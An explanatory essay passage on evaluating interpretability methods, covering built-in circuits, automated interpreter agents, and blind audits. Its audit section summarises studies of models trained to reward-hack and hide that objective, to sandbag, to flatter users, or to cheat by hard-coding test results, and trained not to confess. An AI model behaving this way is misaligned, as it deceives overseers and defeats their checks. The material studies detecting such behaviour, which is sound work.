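Calibrating a method on built-in circuits assumes that they resemble learned ones. Gupta and colleagues offer two kinds of evidence that their networks are realistic. The weights they compared were distributed similarly to those of a network trained normally on the same task. And when they removed everything ACDC had rejected, their networks' accuracy followed that of normally trained networks more closely than the accuracy of Tracr's networks did.

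But the normally trained networks in this comparison were just as small and did the same simple tasks. Each network in the collection does one thing, whereas a language model does thousands at once. Gupta and colleagues didn't test sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on the collection, because such small networks have too few features for the results to mean much.

Another reply, from Lindner and colleagues, is that a method should at least pass tests on compiled models. Similarly, Gupta and colleagues argue that a method that fails on their networks won't give faithful results on large language models. This is plausible but not certain. Gupta and colleagues suggest that some gradient-based methods did badly partly because the gradients in their networks were very small, perhaps as a result of training to perfect scores. A method that failed for this reason might still work on an ordinary network.

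### An automated interpreter with an answer key

After finding the right components, an interpreter must also say what they do. Khan and colleagues tested this second step on 84 circuits from InterpBench, so they could trace each component to the variable it implements in the original program. They gave each component a short description and one of five tags. In the letter-counting network, for example, the part that detects x is tagged "indicator" and the part that averages is tagged "aggregator".

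The agent receives the list of components and some example inputs and outputs, but no description of the task. It records activations or attention patterns before proposing a role for each component, and has up to three rounds to find a role that passes its own tests. It sees the list of tags only at the end, so the tags can't influence its hypotheses.

Khan and colleagues ran the agent with four language models. The last column of this table comes from a later test on Llama-3-8B, an ordinary language model:

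| Model | Correct tags | Quality of descriptions (0 to 1) | Correct account of the task | Correct roles in Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 74% | 0.46 | 63% | 6 of 10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79% | 0.58 | 75% | 8 of 10 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 0.59 | 83% | 1 of 10 |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 67% | 0.25 | 25% | Not tested |

An agent that always answered "mapper" would score 44% on the tags, because 72 of the 163 components have that tag. This makes the tag scores less impressive than they look. The descriptions are a harder test, and even the best ones received little more than half of the available credit.

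Experiments improved these scores only slightly. When Khan and colleagues removed the testing stage and kept the agent's first guess, the quality of Claude's descriptions fell from 0.58 to 0.51, and that of GPT-5.4's from 0.46 to 0.45. They also gave 31 of the tasks to Claude Code, a general programming agent, without prescribing a procedure. It identified the overall task as often as their own agent did, but it intervened on the network in only 15 cases. In four cases it never loaded the network and worked out the task from the examples alone. Correctly identifying a network's overall task is therefore poor evidence that an interpreter has examined the network's components.

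The tests that the agents did plan often missed part of the claim. In one network, a component detects words typical of spam. An agent proposed that it detects spam patterns by combining information from earlier words, but planned a test that did not involve earlier words. The explanation could have passed this test because the component does respond to spam, even though the claim about earlier words was false.

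The results for Llama-3-8B suggest that the worry about built-in circuits is justified. Gemini wrote the best descriptions of the built-in circuits but got only one of ten components right in a circuit that Llama uses to add three numbers. It often mistook a signal that merely accompanied the answer for a cause of it. This is one small circuit, and the researchers inferred the reference roles from interventions, so the last column isn't based on ground truth. But if the ranking of four models can change this much, a good score on built-in circuits is weak evidence that an interpreter can be trusted elsewhere.

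### Grading against a published explanation

Nobody knows the correct explanations for circuits in ordinary language models, so a natural substitute is to check whether a new interpreter reaches the same conclusions as experts. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* with six published circuits, including the one for indirect objects in GPT-2 small. Their agent, based on Claude Opus 4.1, ran its own experiments on each component, then grouped the components by role. GPT-5 judged which of the experts' descriptions best matched each of the agent's explanations.

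The agent seemed competitive with the experts. However, a simpler system, which received a fixed set of experimental results and answered in one go, did about as well. The scores covered only the final explanations, so the agent got no credit for varying the prompts to test its ideas.

Some of the expert explanations were also doubtful. Earlier researchers had labelled one head in Pythia-160M a previous token head, but on 150 samples of general text, it attended most to the previous token in only 42% of cases. The label may fit better on the prompts those researchers used, although the agent didn't consistently find the pattern in its experiments either. An interpreter that accurately reported the head's behaviour would lose marks for disagreeing with the expert label.

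Memory is a more serious problem. When Haklay and colleagues asked Claude directly what it knew about the indirect object circuit, it listed individual heads with their published roles. GPT-5, the judge, also showed signs of remembering the circuit. During its analysis, Claude hadn't mentioned recognising the task and had used few of the original paper's terms, so the researchers could easily have missed that it knew the circuit already. For another task, Claude could guess roughly the right algorithm without any experiments.

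To test whether Claude used the evidence at all, the team mixed the experimental results with scrambled versions. Performance fell substantially once the scrambled part exceeded 70%, but hardly changed below that. They conclude that memory can't fully explain the scores. That seems right, but the test doesn't show how Claude used the evidence. It may have used the results only to decide which remembered role fitted each head, and noise would make that harder too.

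Haklay and colleagues therefore propose a score that doesn't use expert explanations. If two heads do the same job, exchanging their weights should change the model's output very little. For each pair of heads, the team exchanges the weights that determine where the heads attend, and separately the weights that determine what they copy. The distance between the heads is the average effect of the two exchanges:

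distance = ½ (effect of exchanging where they attend + effect of exchanging what they copy)

A good grouping puts heads close to others in their own group and far from the rest. The silhouette score measures this for each head:

s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

Here, a is the head's average distance to its own group, and b is its average distance to the nearest other group. If a is 0.2 and b is 0.5, the score is 0.6. A negative score means the head is closer to another group than to its own.

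On the five tasks tested, random groupings averaged between −0.28 and −0.18, the experts' groupings scored between 0.02 and 0.21, and the agent's groupings averaged between −0.13 and 0.07. So the experts' groupings reflect something about the models that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion, though a score of 0.02 is fairly weak evidence of this.

Like the criteria for the indirect object circuit, the score can't test what the groups do, because renaming the groups would leave every distance the same. Two heads that do nothing on the chosen prompts would also look interchangeable, so the score could be misleading for backup heads. Haklay and colleagues present the method as a proof of concept that solves only some of the problems they found.

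### Searching for something that someone else has hidden

In a blind audit, one group plants a behaviour or objective in a model, and another group tries to discover it. This protects well against confirmation bias because the auditors can't fit their interpretation to an answer they already have.

In an influential 2025 audit of this kind, *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Samuel Marks, Johannes Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to exploit flaws in the process that rewards it and to conceal this objective. Three of the four auditing teams discovered the objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

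We can't tell from the three successes how much interpretability helped, because the 2025 study also used techniques that don't involve looking inside the model. One was to have the model write the user's next message instead of its own reply, which can reveal things it has learned to hide. The auditors also had no harmless models to examine for comparison, so the game couldn't measure how often they would raise false alarms.

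In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) included harmless models in their audit. The auditors had to decide which of five models were concealing their abilities, and they misjudged most of them, even after a second phase in which they could train the models. Probes for deception correctly flagged one underperforming model, but also wrongly flagged harmless models with odd habits, such as overusing double negatives. What the probes detected was therefore not specific to deception.

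After learning the answers, the two sides investigated other methods together, including SAEs, and some looked promising. Taylor and colleagues warn that these results aren't strong evidence that the auditors could have won using those methods. Someone who knows which models should be flagged can keep adjusting a tool until it flags them, which is a form of double dipping.

To measure what interpretability contributes, researchers need to compare the same auditor with and without it. Human auditors can't repeat an audit once they know the answer, so Sheshadri and colleagues used an AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. They planted 14 behaviours, such as flattering the user or quietly favouring Russia's interests, in versions of Llama 3.3 70B. For each behaviour, they combined two ways of planting it with two ways of training the model not to confess, which gave 56 models. The agent investigated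 each model 16 times with each set of tools, and succeeded if any of its ten final guesses was right. This standard is lenient because the agent could make nine wrong guesses and still succeed.

With ordinary conversation alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of its investigations. The most effective addition was a tool in which a second model wrote varied openings for the target model to continue as plain text, which raised this to 58.0%. Tools that use the model's activations did less well:

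- On models that had learned the behaviour from documents describing it, and had the weaker training against confessing, these tools raised the average from 40.2% to 46.9%.
- On models that had learned it from example conversations, with the same training against confessing, they made almost no difference.
- On models with the stronger training against confessing, they lowered success by between three and four percentage points.

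SAEs gave little benefit on average, but they helped in one case. Some of the models expressed scepticism about AI regulation, but only when discussing specific laws. With one of these models, the agent found the bias in 1 of 16 attempts without SAEs and 8 of 16 with them. The SAE showed features related to AI governance and criticism of government, so the agent asked about AI policy until the bias appeared. Two tools that don't look inside the model each led the agent to the bias in 15 of 16 attempts.

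Here the agent used the feature labels to form a hypothesis and the model's answers to test it. This is sensible, but it makes the agent's success weak evidence that the labels were accurate. The agent would have asked much the same questions whether the feature responded to any discussion of government or only to AI regulation. The planted answer was also a description of what the model does, so an auditor can find it and still be wrong about which components produce the behaviour and how.

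The agent also missed a behaviour when the SAE gave it a good clue. On models that cheat at impossible programming problems by hard-coding the expected test results, the SAE showed features for the input and output formats of programming contests, but the agent kept asking generic coding questions. A failed audit may therefore be due more to the auditor than to the tool, and a stronger auditor might learn more from the same features.

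Planted behaviours share the main weakness of built-in circuits. Sheshadri and colleagues cite evidence that the narrow training used to plant them changes a small, easily read part of a model, so behaviours that arise gradually in ordinary training may be harder to find.

### Removing gender from a classifier

Another outside check is to use an explanation to fix something. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, set up a real version of the earlier example in which every doctor was male. They trained classifiers to tell professors from nurses by their biographies, using data in which all the professors were men and all the nurses were women. A classifier that learned only gender would have scored perfectly on this data.

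Their method, which they call SHIFT, has four steps:

1. Find the SAE features that most affect the classifier's answers.
2. Have a person look at each feature and judge whether it is relevant to the task.
3. Set the irrelevant features to zero.
4. If necessary, retrain the final step of the classifier on the same biased data.

They tried this with Pythia-70M and the larger Gemma-2-2B. A person judged 55 of 67 features irrelevant in the first and 43 of 46 in the second, mostly because they seemed to concern gender. The researchers then tested the classifiers on a balanced set with equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses. The gender columns show how often the classifier's answer matched the person's gender, so 50% is ideal:

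| | Pythia: profession | Pythia: gender | Gemma: profession | Gemma: gender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 61.9% | 87.4% | 67.7% | 81.9% |
| Random features removed | 61.8% | 87.5% | 67.3% | 82.3% |
| SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% | 51.5% |
| SHIFT with retraining | 93.1% | 52.0% | 95.0% | 52.4% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 95.0% | 50.6% |

SHIFT with retraining did about as well as training on balanced data, although nobody had used balanced data to choose the features. This result is good evidence that the labels were informative as a group, because a person who had misjudged most of the features would probably have left the bias in place or ruined the classifier.

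The result is much weaker evidence about any single label. The researchers removed 43 of Gemma's 46 features, so they could have removed a few that really concerned nursing. Gemma's accuracy on professions was only 76.0% before retraining, which may be a sign of this mistake. Retraining could have repaired the damage without revealing it.

The random control was also easy to beat. Any 43 features from Gemma's circuit would have included at least 40 of the ones the person chose, so removing them would almost certainly have changed the classifier. The random features must have come mostly from outside the circuit, where few features affect the classifier. Removing 55 random features from Pythia's circuit would have been a tougher control, and could have shown how much the labels added beyond finding influential features.

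In one tougher comparison, Marks and colleagues used the balanced data to find and remove the features that contributed most to the gender bias. On Pythia, this was about as accurate as removing the features the person chose, and on Gemma it was somewhat more accurate (80.8% against 76.0%).

### Is usefulness enough?

Researchers disagree about whether to aim for more than this kind of success. Neel Nanda, who led the study of modular addition, argues for pragmatic interpretability, in which researchers work on real models and judge progress by results, even if they only partly understand the mechanism. Leo Gao defends ambitious interpretability, which aims for circuits that are both necessary and sufficient for a behaviour. He expects this deeper understanding to hold up better when models change.

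Defenders of the pragmatic view have a strong reply to the charge of circularity. A practical test can fail even when every label seems to fit the others, because whether a classifier recognises male nurses, for example, doesn't depend on what anyone calls its features. A practical test also doesn't require a complete explanation, which researchers still lack even for how GPT-2 small chooses between two names. In their study of grammar, Marks and colleagues interpreted small circuits that reproduced only about a fifth of the models' performance, yet the same general method produced a much fairer classifier.

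But success in use may not show which account of the mechanism is correct. Setting unit A to zero stops the toy network completing "Nobel Peace" with "Prize" whether A detects "Nobel" or capital letters. Suppose it detects capital letters, but someone labels it "detects Nobel" and also uses it as an alarm for text about Nobel prizes. The false label does no harm when the goal is to block the completion, but the alarm will go off at every capital letter. The deception probes went wrong in a similar way on models that often used double negatives.

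Methods that use no circuit can also succeed. Marks and colleagues compared SHIFT with concept bottleneck probing, which classifies a biography by how closely the model's representation of it matches a list of chosen concepts. On Gemma, this method reached 90.2% accuracy on professions and 50.1% on gender, close to the ideal of chance. SHIFT did better on professions only after retraining. A fair classifier is therefore weak evidence for any particular account of how the original classifier worked.

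These results favour Gao's view when people want to rely on an explanation in a new setting, and Nanda's when they want to fix a problem they can measure. A balanced test set is enough to check the claim that removing certain features makes a classifier fairer. The claim that one of those features represents, say, women's names needs a separate test. A researcher could predict which biographies the repaired classifier would get wrong if only that feature were put back, then put it back and check.
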